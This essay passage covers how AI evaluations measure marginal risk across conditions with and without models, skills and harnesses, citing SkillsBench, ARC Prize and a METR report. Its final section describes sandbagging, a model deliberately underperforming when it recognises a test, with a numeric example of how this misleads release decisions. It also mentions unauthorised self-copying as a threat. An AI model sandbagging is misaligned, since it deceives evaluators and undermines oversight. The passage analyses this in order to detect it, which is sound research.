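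Suppose researchers split volunteers into four groups and give them all the same difficult task:

| | No model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10% succeed | 30% succeed |
| With the skill | 45% succeed | 50% succeed |

The model adds 20 points for people without the skill and only 5 for people who have it. If the skill is already public, 5 points is the better estimate of what the release would add, at least for people who would find the skill. An experiment that tested only agents would miss this, because a skill always scores zero when there is no model or person to read it. The model could instead provide most of the benefit if a skill told people exactly what to do but required programming that they can't do.

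A model's *marginal risk* is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. The idea became prominent in the 2024 debate about open-weight models, which people compared with closed models and with what anyone could find on the internet. Developers have tested for marginal risk in experiments with people. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had small groups write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans written with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high as those written with only the internet. That comparison doesn't show how much Claude would add for someone who already had a well-written guide.

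The result also depends on the baseline's date. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Skill folders didn't exist then, so if a model could help a novice only by using a skill published in 2026, the whole improvement would seem to count towards the threshold. This rule is cautious, and it stops the baseline from rising whenever someone releases a more capable model. But a developer can't use it to judge whether withholding the model would make much difference now.

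A fair comparison between people and agents also requires that both have the same tools. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its games without a code interpreter or scratch pad. In one experiment with a different harness, Astra could write and run code, and built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't treat the test conditions as equivalent.

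Li and colleagues have estimates of how long each SkillsBench task takes a specialist without AI, but they don't report timing people who were given the skills. Doing this for some of the shorter tasks would take fairly little effort.

### What developers and evaluators do now

Evaluators already separate some of these conditions, mostly for harnesses. ARC Prize plans to label the harness behind each score on its leaderboard. Under a template safety framework from METR, the developer commits to trying several harnesses, training the model to use tools, and reading transcripts for simple failures, to avoid underestimating the model.

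METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, shows how an evaluator can handle things that it doesn't test directly. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors with respect to two threats, the automation of AI research and a model copying itself without permission. Part of the reasoning was that there were no "risk-critical changes to affordances", meaning the things that the model has access to and can do with them. METR also estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. (OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement.)

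The condition about affordances is sensible, but it can stop holding without any change to the model, because somebody may publish a skill or a tool server the week after the evaluation. An evaluator could name the kinds of skills it tried and repeat the test when much better ones appear.

ARC Prize's approach to harnesses would also work for skills. A developer could report the no-skill, registry and curated results side by side, with the names of the skills and the date of the registry copy. Readers could then see that Claude's 51.2% depends on skills that somebody else chose, and that the 35.4% was measured without skills.

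### If the model underperforms on purpose

These comparisons all assume that the model tries equally hard in every arm. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In its 2025 framework update, OpenAI made sandbagging a research category, along with other abilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for regular tracking.

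Suppose a model could pass 50% of the tasks without skills but deliberately passes only 35%, and then passes 51% with them. The skills would appear to add 16 points when they add only 1. The developer would conclude that the skills supplied the ability and might release the model while trying to restrict the skills, but the restriction would have almost no effect. If the model held back only in the arm with curated skills, the skills would look useless and the highest measured pass rate would be too low. If it held back by the same amount in every arm, the measured gain would be correct but all the pass rates would be too low.

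Pass rates can't distinguish these cases from honest results. This may not matter much for SkillsBench, since a model has little obvious reason to deliberately fail at making a pivot table, but it matters more in a test that decides whether the model is released. If a new model does much worse than its predecessor without skills and then improves sharply with them, evaluators should read the transcripts of the no-skill runs before crediting the skills.
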